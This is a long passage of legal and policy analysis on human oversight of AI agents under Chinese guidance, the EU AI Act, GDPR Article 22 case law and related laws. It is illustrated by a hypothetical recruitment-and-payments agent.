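Companies have also made their own promises, as the May opinions encouraged them to do. In July, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcengine and 27 other internet companies signed a pact on how agents collect and use personal data (TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026)). In November, 20 organisations launched a broader convention. A research institute under the industry ministry led the effort, and the participants included Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi.

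ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists the convention's eight measures. They include security, internal governance and user protection, but none reserves the final decision for the user. Another measure is to speed up the use of agents in traditional industries. The founders agreed to be supervised by industry associations and the public, which is a modest commitment when a company's own representatives sit in the association.

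### The 70% target

The most specific figure in Chinese policy on agents is an adoption target. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal for the adoption rate of "new-generation intelligent terminals, AI agents, and similar applications" to exceed 70% by 2027. In the transcript published by Sinocism, an official from the internet regulator described the May opinions as a concrete measure for carrying out that policy. Caixin Global (2026) called them a critical step towards the target.

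The figure combines agents with devices such as smart terminals, and the official did not explain whether it refers to people, companies or something else. If a new phone with an AI assistant counts, China could reach 70% with relatively few agents that act on their own.

Even so, the adoption target conflicts with item 6. Requiring human approval for every rejection makes a recruitment agent slower and less attractive to buy. Officials can be judged on adoption, but nobody has set a figure for how many decisions should stay with people. If a local government has to choose between the two, it will probably put adoption first, since only the adoption target has a deadline.

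Supporters of the policy can reply that control helps adoption. Companies may hesitate to buy an agent that might pay the wrong supplier, and clear limits would reassure them. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think fears of uncontrollable agents are overstated, because people can cap an agent's computing power and spending, restrict its access and shut it down. Those limits are sensible, but they work only if someone sets them, and the opinions don't require employers to do so.

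Meanwhile, the government is encouraging the use of agents and buying them. In April 2026 the State Council encouraged state-owned companies to adopt agents, according to Trivium China (2026). Shanghai's city government has invited bids for a set of shared agents for its own administration (Shanghai Government Procurement, *技术需求*). The budget is almost 66 million yuan, and the supplier has until 31 December 2027 to finish the work.

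## Human oversight as a legal duty in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty backed by fines, unlike China's opinions on agents, which carry no penalties. The duty applies only to high-risk systems, and not before December 2027. The provider must build a system that people can oversee, and the deployer must appoint people to oversee it. Except in one narrow use, the Act does not expressly require a person to approve the system's actions in advance.

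### What the software company must build

Article 14 of the EU AI Act first requires providers to design and build high-risk systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The Act does not define "effectively", though the duty depends heavily on what the word means.

The aim of oversight under Article 14(2) is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters most for risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. If the agent pays €50,000 to a fraudster, the employer has a serious problem, but Article 14 is not meant to prevent it because financial loss is not among the listed risks.

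Only the third paragraph mentions autonomy. It requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so an agent that does more by itself needs stronger measures. But stronger measures need not mean more human attention. The provider can build a measure into the system before selling it, identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the software company might build in a queue that holds each rejection for a day, or tell the employer to have someone reread a sample every week.

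The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do:

| Ability | Possible form in the recruitment agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The manual warns that the agent handles unusual careers badly, and a dashboard shows sudden jumps in rejections |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The screen reminds the employee that the ranking may be wrong |
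| Interpret the output correctly | Each rejection comes with the factors that lowered the applicant's score |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The employee invites a rejected applicant to an interview |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The stop button halts the agent without leaving interviews half-booked |

Every item in the list is something the employee must be able to do. The software company must make it possible for the employee to reverse any of the 320 rejections, but it can comply even if the employee never reverses one. The Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that a simple system needs less than the full set.

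The item on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong, is especially modest. It requires only that the overseer be able to stay aware of the tendency. Researchers who run experiments on reviewers know that people can be aware of the bias and still not resist it.

The fifth paragraph contains the exception, which requires two people to confirm a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it. Since legislators explicitly required human approval before an action for this one use, it is hard to argue that they implicitly required it for recruitment too.

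Some agents arguably still need an approval step. A person can use a power to "reverse" an irreversible action only before the agent acts, as with the user's final decision in China's opinions. A court could therefore decide that oversight of such an agent is not effective unless the agent pauses for approval. The argument is stronger for an agent that fills the last vacancy than for one that sends a rejection, which the employer can withdraw the next day.

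### What the employer must do

The deployer's duties are in a separate article. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 26*, an employer that uses a high-risk recruitment agent must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them;
- feed the agent relevant and sufficiently representative data, as far as the employer controls the data;
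- monitor the agent on the basis of the instructions;
- keep the agent's logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them;
- tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

Article 26's requirement that overseers have the necessary "authority" could help the employee with the stop button. If a manager restarts the agent every morning after the employee has stopped it, the employer has arguably not given oversight to someone with that authority. But Article 26 also preserves the employer's freedom to organise its own resources and sets no ratio of overseers to decisions, so one trained employee could be responsible for 400 applications or 40,000.

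The strictest duty applies when the employer has reason to think that the agent may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. The employer must then suspend the agent and tell the provider and the authority without undue delay. A rule that marks down career gaps could meet this test, because it may disadvantage women who have taken time off to raise children. The employee would then have to report the problem and the employer would have to stop the agent, whereas Article 14 only requires that the agent can be stopped. But the employer must first notice the problem, and an overseer who thinks the rule is a good one won't report it.

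*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act's requirements for deployers are very weak. On this reading, providers must specify oversight measures but deployers need not put them into practice, and Article 26 requires deployers to do little more than monitor passively, suspend use in case of risk, and have competent staff.

This seems too pessimistic where the instructions are specific. If the manual tells the employer to have a person release each rejection, switching off the queue is itself a breach of the employer's duty to follow the instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge this duty but doubt that it clearly extends to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. For a simple mechanism, the provider could make an optional approval compulsory by adding a sentence to the manual. But the provider has a commercial reason to leave that sentence out,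 because it sells to employers who want to spend less time reading applications.

The Act also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a system, in which they examine whom it may harm and plan a response. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, this requirement mainly covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and systems for judging creditworthiness or pricing certain insurance. A city council would have to carry out the assessment for the recruitment agent, but an ordinary private employer would not.

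The 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also softened a duty that applies to both halves of the agent's work. Companies originally had to ensure that staff who use AI were sufficiently AI-literate. Now they have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. An employer could therefore comply by offering a course, even if the employee in charge of the payments learns nothing from it.

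### The fines

The maximum fine for breaching the oversight duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to myctrl.tools' *Art. 14 Human Oversight*. Article 99 applies the higher figure to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized ones. A large employer with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a small employer with a turnover of €40 million up to €1.2 million.

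Either sum is far more than the cost of human review, which would be about €430 for a reviewer paid €40 an hour to spend two minutes on each of the 320 rejected applications. But the fine gives the employer no direct reason to spend that money, because the Act penalises the lack of an ability to intervene, not a failure to use it on each application. The fine should have more effect on the software company, which would be reluctant to sell a recruitment agent without an override.

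The employer and the software company may also answer to different authorities. Where the EU's AI Office supervises the provider, it also supervises deployers in the same corporate group, but national authorities supervise other deployers. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act against the provider, the European Union's amending law gives the office up to four months to say whether it will. In four months, an agent that rejects 320 people a month would reject another 1,280.

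### One agent, half inside the duty

Only the agent's recruitment work is on the high-risk list. Article 26 therefore requires the employee to have the competence, training and authority to oversee its rejections of applicants, but requires none of these for overseeing its payments, even if both appear on the same screen.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) state that having a person make the final decision does not by itself take a recruitment system outside the human oversight duty. Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system, and a human reviewer does not change that purpose. In *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the law firm DLA Piper likewise concludes that a tool that materially influences a hiring decision may be high-risk even if a person makes that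 decision.

This approach makes sense because an employer could otherwise avoid the duty to appoint a competent overseer by appointing an incompetent one. Under the GDPR, by contrast, genuine human involvement can take a decision outside the rule on automated decisions.

Human involvement can still matter indirectly, because how people use a system can help its provider show that it qualifies for an exemption. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task, do preparatory work for a decision or improve work that a person has already finished. A tool that converts CVs into a common format might qualify.

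The employer's agent almost certainly would not qualify for the exemption. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and ranking applicants by their work history is clearly profiling. The European Commission also refuses the exemption to a system whose recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see and which vacancies jobseekers see.

Under the draft guidance, the European Commission would also assess AI systems together if their actions serve a high-risk purpose in combination. This expressly includes "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions". A software company therefore could not avoid the high-risk rules by dividing recruitment among three agents, one to read applications, one to rank them and one to write the emails, and claiming that none of them makes a hiring decision.

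The same guidance makes the status of the invoice work less certain than the list alone does. The Commission would leave a function outside the high-risk category if it is "genuinely separable", contributes nothing to a high-risk purpose, and goes into service independently of the high-risk system. Paying suppliers contributes nothing to recruitment, but the employer bought one agent and switched on both functions together. A strict authority could therefore find that the payment function did not enter service independently and treat the whole agent as high-risk.

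Even then, Article 14 would probably require little oversight of the payments, because the oversight it requires must be proportionate to the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Whatever the law required, a cautious software company would have good reason to sell the two functions as separate products, each with its own account and permissions, so that the employee could stop the recruitment agent without also stopping payments to suppliers.

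All this guidance is provisional. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission missed a February 2026 deadline. It then invited comments until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, and in September it still called the text a draft. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. But Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect the draft to influence how regulators classify systems, and they advise companies to review their own policies.

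### Agents sold for everything

Many companies use a general office agent that can screen job applications, pay invoices and do other tasks on request. Because classification depends on the system's intended purpose, a provider could try to avoid the high-risk duties by leaving recruitment out of its description of that purpose.

Under the draft guidance, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of an agent's purpose if its manuals, contracts and advertising present it as suitable for almost any task and don't consistently exclude those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A sentence in the terms of service that forbids recruitment would not help a provider whose sales video shows the agent sorting CVs. The provider must either build proper oversight or rule out recruitment in all its materials.

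If the provider does exclude recruitment, clearly and consistently, and the employer uses the agent for it anyway, the employer may have changed the agent's intended purpose and legally become its provider. An office manager could cause this by typing, "Read these 400 applications and reject the weak ones." The employer would then have to meet the design duties of Article 14 for software it did not write.

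The 2026 amendment gives a company in this position some help by requiring the original provider to supply technical documentation, explain the system's known limits and ways of failing, and give targeted access for testing. But as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, these duties do not apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. The employer would therefore get no such help if the provider had clearly excluded recruitment.

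That gives the employer a strong reason not to use the agent for recruitment, and is perhaps the closest the Act comes to keeping a general agent away from a particular task. But it only deters employers who know the rule. The Commission is still preparing separate guidance on when a company takes over a provider's duties, so it is not yet certain whether typing an instruction into a chat box is enough to transfer them.

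### The missing standard

None of these texts explains how a software company can tell whether oversight of its agent is effective. A draft technical standard, prEN 18229-1, is supposed to provide the answer. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing it to cover logging, transparency and human oversight, the subjects of Articles 12 to 14. Once the EU publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, a company that follows it will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The standard is voluntary, but few companies will want to prove compliance some other way.

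Most outsiders could not judge the draft in early 2026, because its wording was confidential and it had not yet reached public enquiry, when national standards bodies and the public comment. Nannini and colleagues therefore discuss only its scope and infer from the law what such a standard would have to contain. They conclude that it would have to address the gap in oversight created when a system carries out many steps by itself.

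The European Commission requested the standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, and were still developing the rest, including the one on oversight. They had hoped to finish by the end of 2026 and had planned to skip a final vote on the most delayed drafts.

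*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) tries to turn Article 14 into something an assessor can check, and proposes seven checks on human agency and oversight. These include confirming that a person can take manual control at any time, that operators can supervise the system and intervene, and that tamper-evident logs record its actions. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has also issued guidance on the article, titled *Human oversight guideline*.

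The checks are useful, but Buscemi and colleagues classify all seven as controls, which examine procedures and safeguards, rather than tests, which measure performance. The employer's agent could pass every check without the assessor learning whether the employee would notice a bad rule. It would be easy to design a test that puts 20 wrongly rejected applicants among the 320 and counts how many the employee finds. If the European standard requires only that an override exist, a company could be presumed compliant even if its overseer catches no errors.

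Gardhouse and colleagues also worry that industry's role in writing the standards could weaken the limits on agents. The companies with the most expertise in agents are also the ones a demanding test could hurt most.

### Duties without a record

The standards were late, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. Partly for that reason, they postponed the duties for listed uses such as recruitment to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028.

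Article 14 therefore has no enforcement record. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 about safety incidents, but the Commission could not have been enforcing the oversight duty for recruitment systems.

Neither the lack of fines nor the overrides that companies have already built show whether the Act is working. No authority could have imposed a fine, and a software company may add a stop button in 2026 because it is preparing for December 2027, because a large customer insists on one, or because its own engineers are nervous. To separate these motives, researchers would need to compare the same company's products inside and outside the EU, or find internal documents that give the reason.

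The 16-month postponement is weak evidence that the duties have some force, because companies wouldn't need extra time to comply with a principle that required nothing of them. But the burden comes from the whole package of high-risk requirements, including data quality, documentation and certification, so the delay doesn't show that human oversight is the burdensome part. Companies can also see from the postponement that deadlines can move, which gives them less reason to prepare early.

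Some agents may avoid the duties for longer. According to the European Commission's draft guidance, high-risk systems already in use before a cut-off date, originally 2 August 2026, come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Software companies update agents often, so many agents will probably lose this exemption, but it is unclear whether replacing the underlying model with a newer one counts as a significant change. An employer with an old recruitment agent might refuse an update that would make it fairer in order to keep the exemption.

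South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect earlier, in January 2026, and covers "high-impact" AI, including systems used in hiring. Businesses that develop such AI, or offer products and services that use it, must provide for human management and supervision. Like the EU's law, it doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. It is considerably milder in other respects. An employer that only uses a recruitment agent bought from another company may count as a user and so fall outside the duty, whereas the EU's law gives that employer duties of its own. The maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. So there is no record of fines under the Korean law to learn from yet either.

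### Overseeing what nobody can follow

When the duties start, they may not suit autonomous agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the abilities listed in Article 14 rest on the naive assumptions that a person can understand what the system is doing as it acts and that someone can halt or reverse its actions.

An agent may act faster than anyone can read, and several agents may be passing work to one another. A kill switch that shuts an agent down after a particular event works only if someone has foreseen that event, and a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, needs a safe state to return to. The software company may also know too little about the underlying model to explain the agent's behaviour, because the Act does not require the model's developer to disclose enough detail. Close supervision is also expensive, which undermines the reason for buying an agent.

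The two assumptions can fail separately. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*. The agent lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Anyone reading the log could understand these actions, but only after the agent had given the console away. The recruitment agent has the opposite problem. The employer can reverse its rejections fairly easily, but can't tell from one low score among 400 that the agent is penalising career gaps.

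Defenders of the Act can answer that oversight does not have to happen in real time. Article 14 allows the provider to build measures into the system before selling it. Recital 73, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, describes possible measures: where appropriate, the system should respond to its human operator and have built-in limits that it can't override. The Council of Europe's explanatory report describes similar limits. Neither the recital nor the report is binding by itself.

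*Example: the software company gives the agent no permission to send rejections directly. They go into a queue for 48 hours, and the agent can't shorten the wait. The employee rereads 30 of them, which takes an hour, and can cancel the whole batch. For payments, the agent can transfer money only to suppliers that the accounts department has already approved.*

This is a good reply on reversibility, because the queue lets the employee cancel an action that would otherwise be awkward to undo, however fast the agent works. A list of approved suppliers also takes less foresight than a kill switch, which requires someone to list the events that should trigger it. The supplier list blocks payments to anyone not on it, including frauds that nobody has thought of.

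A pause is a weaker reply on legibility, because it gives the employee time to look at the agent's decisions but doesn't explain them. The employee might reread 30 rejections and find each one plausible. To discover the rule about career gaps, someone would have to compare applicants with and without gaps, or test the agent on pairs of applications that are identical except for a gap. The provider can do this before selling the agent, but would have to repeat it whenever the agent's behaviour changes.

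The Act also requires providers to build in oversight measures only "when technically feasible", and the recital applies only "where appropriate". A provider could offer the queue as an option and leave it off by default.

Nannini and colleagues take a stricter view, arguing that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. If they are right, the poor fit between Article 14 and such agents is a problem for the provider, who may not sell them for recruitment once the duties apply. The software company could respond by keeping the agent's behaviour unchanged between tested versions, or by limiting the agent to sorting applications for a person to read, though the employer would then have to do most of the work it had bought the agent to avoid.

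## The right to a decision by a human being

The 320 rejected applicants don't have to wait until December 2027 for a rule on human involvement, because Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018. Courts and regulators have used it against companies that let software make decisions about people. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the software company to make supervision possible, whereas Article 22 prohibits the employer from leaving certain decisions to a machine unless an exception applies.

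### Three conditions and three exceptions

The leading judgment on the article is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), by the CJEU, the EU's Court of Justice. The court divided the article into three conditions, and it applies only if all three hold:

- there is a decision about a person;
- the decision rests "solely" on automated processing, which includes profiling;
- it has legal effects on that person or affects them "similarly significantly".

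A legal effect changes someone's rights, as when an authority cancels a benefit. An effect can be similarly significant even if nobody's rights change. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention". If the agent rejects an applicant by itself, the case is therefore close to these examples. Targeted advertising usually doesn't have an effect this significant. *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, guidance from the UK regulator, the ICO, treats tailoring marketing to someone's profile as a decision about them, but the old UK version of Article 22 restricted it only if the effect was serious enough.

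The CJEU also held that Article 22 is "a prohibition in principle", which applies even if nobody invokes it. The employer can therefore break the law as soon as the agent sends the rejections, even if no applicant complains. This helps people who don't know about the right. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) mentions a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention.

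A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. The article therefore requires a human to take part before the decision unless an exception applies, in which case a human must be available afterwards to anyone who asks.

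### When a person's involvement counts

Article 22 doesn't apply if a person takes part in the decision, because the decision then no longer rests "solely" on automated processing. In joint guidelines, the EU's data protection regulators rejected a literal reading of this, under which one click would be enough. Dutch lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022) sum up the regulators' position as a rule that human involvement may not be merely symbolic. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Dutch regulator went a little further in a March 2025 draft, which PPC Land reports would require reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use it when a case warrants it.

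The best-known court case on this right involved Uber, whose software looked for signs of fraud by drivers. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, two employees of a risk team had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. The court of first instance in Amsterdam accepted this as human involvement.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act", as quoted by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the risk team worked in Kraków and that nobody had spoken to the drivers. The court had no examples or figures of cases in which the team contacted a driver after a warning and then decided what to do. It found a breach of Article 22 for three of the four drivers, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

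A company that wants to rely on human review therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers did, since their job description proves very little. How often they overrule the software is ambiguous evidence. If the employee reverses three of the agent's 320 rejections, the employee may be approving nearly all of them by habit, or the agent may be right 99% of the time. Notes on individual cases, the time spent on each and any contact with the applicant would be better evidence.

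In related judgments on the same day about Uber and its competitor Ola, the appeal court also treated several less drastic processes as automated decisions, including ride allocation, price calculation and "fraud probability scores". Losing one ride has little effect on a driver's earnings, but software that allocates rides all day largely determines them.

The drivers mainly won information. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, the court ordered Uber to give them access to their data and to the logic behind the decisions, and did not let it withhold relevant explanations as trade secrets. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay the drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

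### How a score becomes a decision

The Amsterdam case was about people who reviewed a machine's decision badly. The CJEU's judgment deals with a harder arrangement, in which one company calculates a score and a person at another company makes the decision.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A woman whom the court calls OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind that information. SCHUFA told her her score and broadly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

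The CJEU rejected that argument in three steps:

1. "Decision" is a broad term in the GDPR, and it can include the calculation of a score.
2. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, which nobody disputed.
3. The German court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low, so the score itself affects the person significantly.

The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision where the score plays "a determining role" in granting credit. It reasoned that otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision and the bank couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen.

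A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that much depends on the third step, which the CJEU took from the German court's description of the facts. The CJEU set no percentage above which reliance becomes "strong". The judgment also did not end credit scoring, since it left open whether German law authorises it. The law firm Michalsons notes that this question went back to the court in Wiesbaden.

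The ruling threatens a popular defence in recruitment, that a person made the final decision. Suppose the agent only ranks the 400 applicants, and the employee rejects everyone below 80th place. The employee has sent every rejection, but the ranking has determined nearly all of them, so a court could treat the ranking as the decision. The parallel is imperfect because SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, which created the gap in legal protection that worried the court. If an employer runs the agent itself, applicants can ask it to explain both the ranking and the rejection. The court's reasoning about the effect of the score would still apply.

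### The explanation a rejected applicant can get

In Austria, a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know why. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the resulting judgment, the company must explain the procedure it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Sending them the algorithm isn't enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

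The court also suggested telling people how far different data about them would have changed the result. This suggestion may be the most valuable part of either judgment for the rejected applicants. An employee who rereads 30 rejections may find each one plausible and never notice that the agent penalises career gaps, whereas an applicant could learn this from a single letter saying "without the two years out of work, you would have had an interview". But the court wrote only that such an explanation could be appropriate, so an employer may try to explain the decision in a less revealing way.

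### What the fines changed

The consequences of a breach can be modest. Berlin's regulator fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000 in 2023 after the bank's software rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good credit history and a high income, according to the database Enforcement Tracker. The city's summary, *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines*, attributes the breach to the bank's refusal to give comprehensible reasons.

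In 2025, Hamburg's regulator fined a financial company €492,000 in a similar case. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) reports that the company had automatically turned down several creditworthy customers and did not adequately explain the refusals when they asked. The company's considerable efforts to improve how it handled such requests reduced the fine, which it accepted. This is unusually good evidence that enforcement changed a company's behaviour, but the change was in how the company answered customers. Nothing in the regulator's account suggests that it had to put a person in charge of refusals.

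In 2021 the Italian regulator fined Foodinho, a food delivery company partly owned by the Spanish firm Glovo, €2.6 million for managing its couriers with algorithms that lacked safeguards. Foodinho scored its couriers and gave those with better scores first choice of working hours. Customer and restaurant feedback made up 20% of the score, according to Inside Privacy's *Italian supervisory authority fines Foodinho over its use of performance management algorithms*, and a second system assigned the orders. The regulator accepted that the automation was necessary for the couriers' contracts, so Foodinho could keep it. Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l* lists the safeguards the company had to add, including access to human intervention, a way for couriers to contest decisions, and regular checks of the algorithms for errors and discrimination.

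Foodinho had 60 days to act. In 2024 the regulator found that couriers still had no route to human intervention and fined the company a further €5 million. The case covered about 35,000 couriers, according to Enforcement Tracker. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* reports that the company sent standard messages when it blocked accounts, without telling couriers that they could object. Foodinho had to rewrite those messages and stop processing couriers' biometric data, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. It also had to introduce the human intervention that had been required since 2021.

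In the case file quoted by Garante Privacy (2024), Foodinho said in its defence that an employee had deactivated a courier's account by hand. It said the system then automatically sent the usual notice by mistake, although the courier had broken no rules. Even if a person did make the decision, the courier would have had no way to tell.

The Dutch regulator imposed the largest fine, €824,990,000, on Uber in August 2026. It followed complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Uber also failed to inform drivers properly about this.

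Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The fine may well be reduced. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far.

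The decision also gives little guidance on how much review is enough, because the regulator found no review at all. The French regulator, CNIL, which worked on the case, refers in *Automated decisions* (2026) to a "complete absence of human intervention". The case therefore doesn't establish whether it is enough for an employer's staff to glance at each rejection.

It is unclear whether the rule changed what Uber's software was allowed to do. The regulator says Uber has stopped the violations, and Uber describes the policies as "discontinued years ago" (Vimal (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m*). If so, the fine came too late to have caused the change. Legal pressure could have caused it, since the French complaint dates from 2020 and the first Dutch judgments from 2021, but Uber hasn't published its reasons. The case is still stronger evidence of a rule's effect than anything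 available for the OECD's or UNESCO's principles, because a named company withdrew a power from its software while drivers were suing over it.

PPC Land also lists an Austrian ruling against automated credit scores in 2025 and a Berlin judgment of August 2026 against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers. In the Netherlands, the foundation WIE International has sued Uber over automated pay and ride allocation. Its summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, includes a preliminary estimate by the consultancy Oxera that 48% of the Dutch drivers in its data ended up earning less per hour. These are the foundation's claims, and no court has ruled on them. If the foundation wins, Article 22 would apply to decisions that software makes many times an hour, and a company could hardly have a person review each one.

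### Decisions that only a human may make

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 is stricter than the GDPR for people who work through apps such as Uber. It allows only a human being to decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or to take any other decision that harms the worker as much. It makes no exception for cases where the worker consents or a contract makes an automated decision necessary. Platforms must also have enough competent staff to oversee their systems, with authority to override automated decisions and protection from dismissal for doing so.

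This is close to the reserved class of decisions in China's opinions on agents, except that legislators have specified which decisions it includes. The directive also gives workers the right to have a person review significant decisions, and The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists this right among the main rules on algorithms. A platform normally has two weeks to reply to a request for review.

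In the Amsterdam case, two people in Kraków made Uber's decisions, at least formally. A platform could again hire someone to click "confirm". To stop that from meeting the requirement, national courts would have to interpret "a human being" as someone who actually considers the case.

In most countries they can't do so yet. A directive takes full effect only once each member state has written it into national law, and all but four states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). The day before, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) had listed only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Lithuania appears to be the fourth, judging by *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026).

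About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. Those in the other 23 countries still depend mainly on Article 22 and existing national law. Germany had no government bill in early November, when *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reported that the upper house of parliament was urging the government to present one. The paper also supports a ban on subcontracting in food delivery, where a courier's formal employer is often not the company that runs the app. That arrangement makes it harder to say whose employee should make the decision.

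The running example falls outside the directive, because the employer isn't a platform and the applicants don't work for it.

### Britain, California, China and a pending EU change

Other legal systems have kept the idea of a human decision but attached different consequences to it.

| Law | When it applies | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Protection from the decision, unless an exception applies; then human intervention on request |
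| UK reform of 2025 | Significant decision with no "meaningful human involvement" | Information, human intervention and a right to contest; tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive data |
| California's privacy regulations | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Notice, an explanation and, with exceptions, a right to opt out |
| China's privacy law, Article 24 | Automated decision with a major influence on a person's rights and interests | An explanation and a right to refuse a decision made only by automated means |

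The UK has moved furthest from the EU. Its data protection law used to include the same Article 22, but EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* shows that Articles 22A to 22D have now replaced it. A British employer may generally let an agent reject applicants, provided the employer tells them and lets them ask for a person afterwards. However, the new law includes the word "meaningful" in its test of human involvement. Anyone applying that test must also consider how far profiling produced the decision, which resembles the CJEU's reasoning about SCHUFA.

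California has the most useful definition of human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret an automated system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. An inspector could check all three by interviewing the reviewer and looking at the files. Companies that already use such systems for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. But an employer can avoid offering an opt-out, for instance by letting applicants appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

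Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law protects job applicants less than its wording suggests. An applicant can refuse a decision made only by an AI agent, but first has to know that the agent made it. The law also doesn't require the employer to then read the application carefully.

The EU may soon move towards the British position. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22, in a package separate from the AI Act amendment that became law in July 2026. According to PPC Land, the new text would replace the individual right with a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. It would also state that a company may fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it. The proposal had not become law by August 2026, when the Dutch regulator fined Uber under the existing article.

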